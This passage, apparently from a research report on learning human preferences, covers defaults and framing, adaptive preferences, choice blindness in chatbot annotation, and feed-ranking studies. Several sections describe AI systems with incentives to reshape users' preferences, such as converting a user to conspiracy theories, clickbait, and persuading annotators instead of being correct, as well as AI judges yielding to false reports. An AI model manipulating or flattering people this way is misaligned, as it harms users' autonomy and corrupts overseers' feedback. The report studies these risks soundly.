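Most of these employees probably wanted to be in the plan. The two more careful estimates of the share who did are 75.0 and 69.2 per cent, although they rest on quite different accounts of why people follow defaults. The estimates differ more for the employees who follow the default. About seven in ten of them wanted to be in the plan according to one estimate, and little more than half according to the other.

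### Making the frame easier to resist

Researchers can learn more about followers by changing how many people follow. Goldin and Reck use the term "decision quality instrument" for anything that changes this number without changing what people prefer. Examples include the time people have to decide, the amount of paperwork, and whether they have to remember a ten-digit number while choosing. In their illustration, which again uses invented figures for the privacy forms, the company randomly gives some customers a version that is harder to get right, perhaps with a time limit, and others an easier one.

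| | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Share data under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Share data under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Choose consistently | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent customers who prefer sharing | 53% | 47% |

The easier version makes another 20 per cent of customers consistent. Sharing under opt-in rises by only 5 points, so 25 per cent of these customers prefer sharing. The other 75 per cent prefer privacy but had been sharing their data whenever sharing was the default.

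The easier version changes the conclusion. Under the harder version, most consistent customers want to share, and the proportion of all customers who want to could be anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent. Under the easier version, that range narrows to between 45 and 50 per cent. If researchers tested several progressively easier versions, they could plot preferences against the proportion of people who choose consistently, and extend the line to the point where everyone does. The extension would be a guess, because the last few people to choose consistently may differ from the rest.

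An instrument must not itself change people's preferences. Extra time to think probably doesn't, but a free session with a financial adviser might, if the adviser talks people into wanting something. The only direct check is to apply the instrument where no frame is influencing people and see whether their choices change.

### When the assumptions fail

The first assumption fails if people take the default as advice about what is good for them. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened with enrolment. If employees had read the default contribution rate as a recommendation, those whom the company had not enrolled automatically might have moved their contributions to it, but they did not. The assumption would also fail if living under a default gradually changed what people wanted.

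The second assumption holds by design when a computer assigns frames at random. The pension study compares people hired at different times, and the later group was somewhat lower paid and younger, with 37 per cent under 30, compared with 31 per cent of the earlier group. That difference is small compared with the 37-percentage-point rise in enrolment.

The third assumption is the most doubtful, because people can make the same mistake under every frame. Suppose a firm offers a bonus of $100 today or $120 in a month, and makes one of them the default. An employee who undervalues anything after today by 20 per cent treats the later bonus as worth $96. She takes the $100 whichever option is the default, so the method identifies the smaller bonus as her preference even though she chose it by mistake.

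Not every kind of present bias causes this problem. If an employee puts off the form for months but fills it in sensibly when she finally gets to it, her eventual choice is sound, and she simply follows the default in the meantime. Where the bias does affect the choice itself, the company could vary the dates as well as the default. The same employee would choose $120 in two months over $100 in one. Goldin and Reck suggest first removing the effect of the default at each date, then using the difference between dates to estimate the bias. Somebody still has to decide that the patient choice is the right one, and Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would argue the opposite, on the grounds that a reward is properly appreciated only when it is close.

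Goldin and Reck estimate that in the groups of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent choosers preferred to stay out of the pension plan. This might be present bias. But employees could keep the company's contributions only after two years in the job, so those who expected to leave soon had a good reason not to join. The estimated preference for enrolment in each group closely tracked how many of its members were still there after two years, which is some reassurance that the estimates don't just reflect present bias.

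The fourth assumption fails if some people do the opposite of whatever the default suggests. The method counts these defiers as consistent choosers. Half of them see each form, so they are counted equally on both sides and move the estimate towards one half. The true figure for consistent employees would be above 77.7 per cent. If 5 per cent of all employees were defiers, the figure would be (49.1 − 5)/(63.2 − 10), or 83 per cent.

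Conclusions about the whole population are less reliable. Suppose 55 of every 100 customers share their data when privacy is the default, and 60 do when sharing is the default. Most customers could still prefer privacy. The same figures would result if 20 customers always share, 5 never do, 40 follow the default and 35 defy it. If all the followers and defiers prefer privacy, then 80 of the 100 customers want privacy, yet a majority shares data under either default.

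Such a population would be very unusual, since defaults seldom make people less likely to choose the default option. Still, without the fourth assumption, the pension analysis shows only that at least 35.0 per cent of employees prefer enrolment. Goldin and Reck found no group that joined less often under automatic enrolment. This rules out groups dominated by defiers, but every group could still contain a few.

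### Whether an active choice settles the matter

Researchers would not need these methods if they could find one frame that shows what everybody wants. Goldin calls this a revelatory frame, and the usual candidate is an active choice, in which there is no default and people must pick an option.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, studied an American financial company that had required active choices more or less by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The company then switched to telephone enrolment, and employees who never called stayed out of the plan. After three months, 69 per cent of those hired under the first system had joined, compared with 41 per cent under the second. The gap narrowed to 17 points after two years and to 5 points after three and a half.

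The employees who had to telephone took 30 months to reach 69 per cent enrolment. Since everyone who joined did so against the default, this is good evidence that the early active choices were not just the product of a deadline. Carroll and colleagues also found that employees who chose actively picked contribution rates close to those that similar employees reached after 30 months, and varied no more haphazardly around them. When the company changed systems, it also improved the plan in other ways, such as by introducing loans, which if anything should have raised enrolment under the telephone system.

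The 69 per cent figure also matches the lowest of Goldin and Reck's estimates for everyone, but this is weak support at best, because the figure comes from a different company with a more generous employer contribution.

Active choice also has problems. About 5 per cent of employees never returned the form, and the company quietly left them out of the plan, so staying out was still the default. Goldin adds that removing the default may only hide a bias towards the status quo. Joining feels like a change to someone who has never had a pension plan, but staying out feels like a change to someone who had one in her last job. With an explicit default, a researcher at least knows which way the bias runs.

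People may also lack the knowledge to choose. Carroll and colleagues think employees understand how much they should save better than which funds to buy. When the company in Madrian and Shea's study began enrolling new employees automatically, existing employees moved money into the default fund, apparently taking it as advice, but did not adopt the default contribution rate. Employees who are forced to choose between funds may therefore reveal little more than their confusion.

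Small errors in a supposedly revelatory frame can matter a great deal. In another of Goldin's examples, a sandwich shop gives each customer an apple or an orange. When apples are nearer the till, 52.5 per cent of customers take an orange. When oranges are nearer, 82.5 per cent do, and when neither is, 60 per cent do. If the last figure shows what everybody prefers, the share of followers who prefer oranges is

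(0.60 − 0.525) / (0.825 − 0.525) = 0.25

The shop should therefore put the apples in front, even though most customers prefer oranges. But if the neutral display was slightly off and 70 per cent of all customers really prefer oranges, the share among the customers who matter for the decision becomes 58 per cent, and the shop should put the oranges in front. A 10-point error about all customers produces a 33-point error about this group.

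### What a learner would record and randomise

A system that learns rewards from choices would first have to record the frame, meaning which option was the default, the order of the options, and the wording. Ordinary logs of what people chose are not enough, since every formula above needs separate rates for each frame.

The system would then have to assign frames at random. Setting each customer's default to their predicted choice breaks the second assumption, because the customers who see sharing as the default are those already inclined to share. Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) shows that the method still works if assignment is random among people with the same recorded characteristics. The system would have to keep the information it used to set each default, and sometimes assign different defaults to customers for whom that information is the same.

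When there are several kinds of frame, such as order and default, the simplest approach is to compare the two extremes. Some people would see sharing listed first and already ticked, and others would see privacy presented that way. For menus with a natural order, such as contribution rates, the system can split the menu into two options, such as saving more than 5 per cent or not, then repeat this at other points.

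To learn about followers, it would also have to randomise something that makes the frame easier to resist, which requires far more data. By the formulas in the appendix, 1,000 customers on each privacy form would give a margin of error of about 3 points on the 53 per cent. With 1,000 customers in each of the four combinations of form and difficulty, the margin on the 25 per cent would be about 17 points. Reducing it to 3 points would require more than 30,000 customers in each combination.

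A learner can use these group results to interpret one person's choice. If the assumptions hold and between 45 and 50 per cent of customers prefer sharing, all of them will be among the 65 per cent who share under the harder opt-out form. A customer who shares under that form then has a 69 to 77 per cent chance of actually preferring to share. Testing one person repeatedly under different frames seems more direct, but Goldin warns that the first choice can affect later ones. Someone who has already thought the question through may ignore the next default.

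The same arithmetic applies to annotators who compare chatbot answers. Suppose 70 per cent pick answer A when it appears first and 50 per cent when it appears second. Shuffling the order and pooling the results gives 60 per cent, or a reward difference of 0.41 with β = 1. Analysing the two orders separately shows that 80 per cent of annotators choose consistently and that 62.5 per cent of these prefer A, which gives a reward difference of 0.51. The correction is incomplete if some annotators are guessing. Guessers pick the second answer half the time, whichever answer it is, so they are counted as consistent annotators split evenly between A and B, which pulls the estimated share preferring A towards one half.

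## Preferences that the environment itself creates

Goldin and Reck's method works only if a frame changes what people choose without changing what they prefer. The fourth premise extends this condition to the whole environment, which must not have created the preference the learner infers.

An environment can hide a preference, as when an employee who wants the cash stays in the pension plan because leaving is tedious. It can also create a preference at the moment of choice. Suppose another employee has never thought about saving and has no preferred contribution rate, but picks 6 per cent because the form lists 3, 6 and 9. Finally, an environment can make a lasting change to a preference, as when a reluctant saver comes to like saving after five years of deductions.

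If a default hides an employee's preference, a learner can recover it by comparing her choices under different frames. If filling out the form creates the preference, the learner's estimate reflects the form as much as the employee, and a different form would not have revealed a truer rate. If the environment has changed her preference, the learner may have measured it perfectly, but she might have wanted something else had she joined another company.

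A firm could partly separate these cases with an experiment. Suppose it automatically enrols a random half of its new staff in a savings plan, and after five years asks everyone to choose afresh with no default. If 60 per cent of each half choose the plan, the default did not change what people wanted overall. If 75 per cent of the enrolled half and 45 per cent of the others choose it, the default's effect lasted after the default was removed. If many people answer differently a month later for no apparent reason, they probably had no settled preference. The 75 to 45 result would not show whether the enrolled staff had learned something true about saving or had merely got used to saving.

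### Wanting what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1982) used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people fit to what they can get. Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, nobody harms the fox by keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he can't have them, so his distaste is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach.

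A learner would struggle to spot this, because the fox's revealed and stated preferences agree. He doesn't reach for the grapes, and he says they are sour. Something similar could happen on a news app that mostly offers short articles. A reader who once enjoyed long ones may find them tedious after a year, skip the few that appear, and say in a survey that she prefers short ones.

Adapting one's wants to circumstances is often sensible, though. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) discusses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's example of a child who stops wanting to fly like a bird, and so avoids a lifetime of frustration. Elster also approved of character planning, in which people recognise their limits and deliberately reshape their aims. For example, someone who moves to a town without an opera house might try to love choral singing instead.

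The opera lover and the fox both change what they want because of what is available, so it is hard to say why only the fox has gone wrong. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's work and rejects them all. One is that adaptation happens to a person, whereas planning is something the person does, but a planner's new wants have causes too. Another is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the process that makes people hungry or sleepy.

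Elster's remaining answer is that drives shape the fox's wants, while the planner's wants come from preferences about which preferences to have. Colburn replies with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but wishes she were the sort of wife who wanted to. If preferences about preferences always took priority, suppressing her resistance would put her more in charge of her life, which seems backwards.

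Colburn answers that adaptation works through covert influence, meaning that the person must be unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he realised he thought so only because they were too high. A hungry person, by contrast, can know why she wants food and still want it. *Colburn on covert influences* (2011), a published reply, argues that this does not show anything wrong with preferences formed this way. There is some reason to agree, since a man who can no longer climb and sincerely comes to find mountains dull may be happier for it, even if he would deny that his inability to climb had anything to do with it.

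Learning also changes preferences, but through what a person finds out about the options. A reader who tries twenty long articles and finds them padded has a reason to avoid the next one, whereas the fox never tasted the grapes. Franklin and colleagues draw on Colburn's account to accept learning and character planning as ways of changing preferences and reject manipulation and induced addiction. Bringing back the missing option could help distinguish learning from adaptation. If the fox eats the grapes as soon as someone lowers the vine, his distaste depended on being unable to reach them. If the reader still skips long articles after a month of being offered good ones, the result is less clear, because she may have discovered that she prefers short ones or lost the habit of concentrating.

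Calling someone's preference adaptive can also be insulting. Nussbaum describes women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and, having known nothing else, did not think this was bad. She separates such cases from that of the child who gives up on flying by using a list of things that everyone has a right to expect. She holds that governments must offer these things but that people may turn them down. Terlazzo accepts that this respects people's freedom to live by their own convictions, but argues that it is disrespectful in another way, because it does not recognise the value of preferences that conflict with the list.

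The same objection applies to a learner that discounts preferences it classifies as adaptive. Suppose a pension assistant classifies a nun's lack of interest in money as adaptive and keeps recommending funds. It would be treating her as someone who doesn't know her own mind. It would be less insulting to judge her options instead of her preference, and give her choice less weight only if she had few real alternatives. But then the people with the fewest options would also have the least influence on what the system learns. Offering them more options, where the system can, would avoid both problems.

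### Choices that people fail to recognise

Adaptive preferences take time to form, but people may form other preferences only when someone asks about them. According to *Constructive Alignment*, people's preferences can differ depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If so, asking the question helps form the preference.

Choice blindness experiments test how well people know their own choices. A researcher secretly swaps the option a person picked for the one they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice. In the original experiment, people chose between two faces and noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps. Wu (2026) tried this in *Aligning to Illusions* with the kind of comparison developers use to train chat assistants.

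Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed a single answer, described it as the one they had selected, and asked why it was better. For four pairs per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91 per cent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none.

One participant preferred an answer explaining how the name Lucifer became linked with the planet Venus. The next page showed a confused answer that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate, and quoted the mistake as the reason.

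Such cases were in the minority, however. Wu used AI models to identify which answer each explanation referred to, and checked the results. In 42 cases (21 per cent), people gave reasons that fitted only the swapped answer. In 69 cases (34.5 per cent), their reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. Another 71 explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to trace to either answer.

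The study is good evidence that people will defend a choice they didn't make, so a fluent explanation does little to show that a label reflects a settled preference. It is much weaker evidence that people had no preference to begin with. A diner may prefer the first of two wines and later forget which glass it was in. If she picks the same wine at another blind tasting, she had a preference all along, even though she forgot which glass she chose. Noticing a swap in Wu's study also required memory, because the page showed only one answer, unlabelled.

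The explanations that fitted the original answer suggest that many people remembered something about their choice. Some may have noticed the swap but said nothing. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap later described the manipulation in a questionnaire. Anyone who criticised the answer on the screen without saying it was not theirs also counted as having missed the swap.

The study also does not show that 91 per cent of labels are wrong. The participants made their choices before the swap, and ordinary annotation involves no swap. To find out how many preferences people had formed on the spot, a researcher would have to show them the same pairs again, perhaps a week later and in a different order. Wu leaves this test of stability for future work.

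Wu cites evidence that misreporting people's choices to them can affect their later choices. In one experiment, researchers swapped people's choices between faces, and the swaps carried over into their next choices. In another, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. *Constructive Alignment* adds that choosing changes preferences mostly when they are already weak or uncertain. A feed that tells a user she liked a video she barely noticed might therefore help create that preference.

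### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Wu next tested how much unstable labels would matter. Wu took 160,800 pairs of answers that people had already compared, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained reward models on them. Wu measured the signal as the average gap between the rewards a model gave to preferred and rejected answers in a separate test set. Reversing 16.3 per cent of the labels halved this gap for a small model, and reversing 32.6 per cent halved it for a model about 23 times larger.

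Developers usually check accuracy instead, which is how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher reward. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when a tenth of the labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when three tenths were.

The standard choice model helps to explain the difference. If an answer wins a share p of its comparisons and a random share s of the labels is reversed, it will seem to win

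p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If the better answer wins 73 per cent of comparisons (p = 0.73) and no labels are reversed, the reward difference is 0.99. If 30 per cent of the labels are reversed, the better answer appears to win 59 per cent of comparisons and the difference falls to 0.37. The better answer is still ahead, so a measure that records only which answer is ahead does not change. In this example, the order holds until half the labels are reversed.

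The models also began to rank some pairs differently, whereas a gap that shrank equally for every pair would have done no harm. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, the small model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 11 per cent of test pairs, and with 30 per cent reversed, on 20 per cent. Disagreement rose to 40 per cent when Wu reversed the 30 per cent of labels on the closest pairs, compared with 23 per cent when the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs. Close pairs matter because people are least likely to have a settled preference about them.

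Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers scored no higher than random ones on the uncorrupted model, but their scores on the corrupted model kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew. A developer who looked only at the corrupted model's scores would think the system was improving.

Random reversals are a fairly mild test because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. If an interface led all annotators to favour confident answers, the reward model would learn to score those answers higher, and its accuracy on labels collected through the same interface might not fall.

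Using AI judges does not remove the problem. Wu asked fifteen language models to compare 200 pairs of answers, then calmly told them they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. But the models could still see their earlier answer and their reasons for it. When Wu had them initially give only a label, without reasons, four models accepted significantly more false reports. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

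Most models also changed their choices under mild pressure. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4 per cent of the time. A model that recalls its choice perfectly may therefore still abandon it when someone disagrees, although stronger models released since then may behave differently.

### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

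If the way a question is asked affects the answer, researchers could try asking it in a way that suits their learning algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses 1 point for each move, and gains 1 for each coin it collects and 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers taught participants these values, then asked them to compare short stretches of driving.

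People can compare two stretches of driving by the points earned along the way (the partial return) or by how far the driving fell short of the best possible (the regret). Suppose two vehicles each start six moves from the goal. Vehicle A makes three moves away from it and collects two coins, while vehicle B makes three moves towards it and collects none.

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
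| Points so far (partial return) | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible score from there | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Total | 40 | 44 |
| Regret, if 44 is the best possible total | 4 | 0 |

Partial return favours A, but regret favours B. Most learning algorithms assume that people choose by partial return, which means counting points. If a participant picks B because it drives better, such an algorithm will infer that coins are bad, since B differs from A only in having collected none.

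Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the assumed model in three ways. They showed people the partial return or regret of each stretch, trained them to calculate it, or changed the question. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to use partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage people to use regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". They also trained people who then judged a different game, and tried the questions in a version of the delivery game with tunnels that led to random places. For that version, they added a question meant to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up.

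| Intervention | Intended basis for choices | Did choices fit it significantly better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changed question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
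| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changed question, random tunnels | Points and end position | No | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Mixed |

The researchers judged a learned reward by how often a vehicle that maximised it played nearly perfectly. Displaying the figures had clear effects but is impractical because it requires knowing the reward in advance. Each version of that experiment had about 40 participants, but each version of the others had only nine or ten, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Training people to use regret may have failed to carry over because it tired them out. The untrained participants were also already choosing roughly in line with regret, which left less room for improvement. In the game with tunnels, the question about points and end position significantly shifted people towards regret instead, which the researchers had not intended.

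Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this as better measurement, saying that they change how people express what they want without changing the underlying reward function. That is a fair description of the game, because participants knew what the coins were worth and a clearer question helped them report it in a form the algorithm could use. Doctors do much the same when they ask patients to rate pain from 0 to 10. The researchers could also check the learned reward against the real one, and the match usually improved.

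But the underlying reward stayed the same because the researchers had told participants what everything was worth, so participants had no preferences of their own for the training to change. An annotator who compares chatbot answers does have her own preferences. She may value an explanation that helps a student solve the next problem alone. If the developer asks her which answer has better immediate outcomes, she may ignore that benefit. Her choices will then fit the assumed model more closely, but only because the question excluded something the model could not represent. If she answers that question for months, she may also start to care less about what happens to the student afterwards.

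A better fit between people's choices and the preference model therefore cannot show whether an intervention improved measurement or steered people further. Even in the game, training people to use partial return made their choices fit the model better but made the learned reward worse. Where nobody knows the real reward, a developer needs another check, such as whether annotators give similar answers once the training has worn off. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting several sets of comparisons, each with a different question. A question about partial return can show that people would rather win a lottery than lose it, while one about regret can show that they think buying a ticket is a bad decision. Keeping both answers seems safer than training people to give only one.

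### When the learner can change what people want

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues influenced people on purpose. A system that maximises a learned reward may do so without anyone intending it, simply because some people are easier to please than others. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. (Micah Carroll, who led this work, is not the Carroll of the pension study.)

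Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgments. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. An action can therefore be good by the reward function a person has on Monday and bad by the one they have on Friday, and the model does not specify which function should count.

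In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 for the original Bob. If the system shows him conspiracy theories for n steps, and Bob's current preferences are used to score each step, the total is

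−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total depends heavily on which version of Bob does the scoring:

| Steps | Bob at each step | Bob as he was at the start | Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

A system that maximises Bob's current approval breaks even on changing him after two steps and gains from the third onwards, because the loss occurs only once while the benefit recurs at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a preference change is permanent. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than the system could ever achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

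Recommender systems that maximise long-run clicks work roughly like this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The system in Bob's case has exact information about what he wants at every step and still has an incentive to change his preferences, whereas the learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's example of manipulative adverts was uncertain about what the person wanted.

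One remedy is to score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the system won't try to change that. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system measures his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest by chance, it will try to convert him back, because it still serves his old preferences. Measuring his preferences again might not help, because by then Bob may sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

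Fixing the initial preferences doesn't always stop the system from changing them, either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The system encourages him, but when he becomes a poet, he hates it. The system then has to keep him writing, because his original self would have wanted that.

Shortening the system's planning horizon has mixed effects. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, because the loss comes first and the gains come later. But it may show people clickbait, which gets a click now and loses their trust later. A longer horizon would include that loss.

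Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue:

| Objective | How the system scores an outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Rewards this even more strongly |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Locks those preferences in |
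| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them to improve on these |
| Constrained real-time reward | By their preferences at each step, but the system must not alter how these develop | Often leaves little to do |
| Myopic reward | By their preferences at the next step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
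| Unambiguous benefit | By every set of preferences they could come to have, none of which may be worse served than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The final reward resembles the one developers use to train chat assistants, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that persuades the annotator can then score as well as a correct one. Under this objective, the system has an incentive to convert Bob even if it acts only once.

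Every objective in the comparison either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use in some settings. The examples are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The comparison also assumes that someone can say what would have happened if the system had done nothing, which is difficult for a feed people have used for years.

We also cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a change is bad. Suppose the −100 is a child's first violin lesson and each +100 is a later lesson that she enjoys. The calculation is the same as for Bob, but many parents would be pleased with the result. Whether the child's later approval settles the matter is a question about endorsement. The two cases differ in how the change came about, which the model cannot score directly. Its reward functions can represent Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories,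 but not a wish to change his mind only when someone shows him good evidence. Franklin and colleagues call such wishes preference-change preferences. To respect them, a system would have to learn what Bob thinks of the ways it might change him, preferably before it does so.

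## What people choose compared with what they say

Bob's clicks cannot show what he thinks of being turned into a conspiracy theorist, so somebody would have to ask him. His answer would be a stated preference, which might conflict with his clicks. Researchers have found such conflicts among users of social media and chat assistants, though the size of the gap depends on which behaviour they count and how they ask.

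### Tweets that people did not ask for

In early 2023, Twitter's main feed ranked tweets by predicting whether each user would, for example, reply, retweet or linger for two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether users wanted the tweets this ranking picked. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one, what emotions it expressed and, if it was political, how it made them feel about each political side.

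The most recent tweets are a useful baseline because they depend on whom people decided to follow, but not on what they react to. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from this baseline, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
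| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average ranked selection would beat about 52 per cent of the chronological ones on how much users wanted the tweets, but only about 43 per cent for political tweets. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform when they got the ranked feed. A learner that treats time spent as a sign of preference would infer that users want this feed, including the political tweets that they rated lower.

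Milli and colleagues compared people's answers with Twitter's predictions of their behaviour, not with their own clicks, so the study does not show that people disowned tweets they had clicked on. The finding about time spent also comes from other users. Even so, this is the right comparison for judging the ranking, because the predictions determine what people see.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from people's answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty each person had judged. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger, were less partisan, and contained less hostility between political sides. The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents. It was less hostile because it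 dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

Ranking posts by what people said they wanted produced a calmer but more politically one-sided feed. An earlier study of Facebook found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by people's answers showed them less content from their own group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, in which case they will keep doing so when a survey gives them time to think.

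The result may also reflect which tweets were available. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, so participants may have had few polite tweets from opponents to choose from. People who rejected insulting tweets from the other side might have accepted civil ones. When the researchers broke ties by favouring tweets without hostility towards opponents, the feed became much less hostile but no more one-sided. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the figures may not hold for everyone.

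### Values that people hold and posts they reply to

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same platform, by then called X, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. They then used a language model trained on people's judgements to label the values expressed in posts from accounts each user followed, and measured which of these posts the algorithm promoted to the "For You" feed.

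The researchers ranked values by how much each person cared about them and by how common they were in the posts, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between people's values and the posts of accounts they followed, and −0.15 between people's values and those the algorithm promoted. People followed accounts that roughly matched their values, and the algorithm then slightly favoured posts that matched less well.

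The lean was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study by the same team gave −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans.

One might conclude that people's behaviour conflicts with their values, but Epstein and colleagues found that this depends on the behaviour. They recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours and correlated their values with those in the posts they responded to:

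| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts fit people's values about as well as the accounts they follow. Replies do not, presumably because people often reply in order to argue. (A Stanford University summary of the study reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but these figures point that way only for replies, and only among Democrats.)

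Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagements, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user's last 100 responses were 7 replies and 93 likes, and the algorithm gave 27 points for each reply and 1 for each like, the replies would contribute 189 points and the likes 93. Two thirds of the score would then come from posts the user was arguing with. The real algorithm weights predictions instead of past actions, but the effect is similar.

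Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment, and their evidence on replies is limited. They had 961 labelled engagements from 149 people, of which about 65 would be replies at a rate of 6.8 per cent. Still, X seems to have reached the same conclusion. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, saying the reply predictor was the largest source of "ragebait". According to Bier, the company reduced ragebait roughly tenfold by giving that predictor a large boost for friends' posts. If so, X improved the feed by changing what it inferred from replies, without asking users anything.

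A person's values can also differ from their preferences about posts. Someone who cares about nature may want to read a senator's post arguing for drilling in a national park, even though it expresses the opposite value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to measuring what people want to see, because its participants set up feeds around values they selected. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feeds. This suggests that engagement ranking is a poor guide to what users would ask for, though it doesn't put posts in the opposite order.

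### Ratings before and after regret

Users of chat assistants can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is a quick form of stated preference. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such ratings to study conversations that might weaken people's own judgement. They looked for three dangers in conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The assistant might distort a user's beliefs, for instance by confirming that relatives are spying on them. It might make moral judgements on the user's behalf, such as declaring a partner "toxic". Or it might take over a personal action, such as writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

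Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare: about 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers applied the same classification to a separate sample of over 500,000 that users had chosen to rate, and compared the share of thumbs-up ratings these conversations received with the sample average.

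| What the assistant might distort | Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
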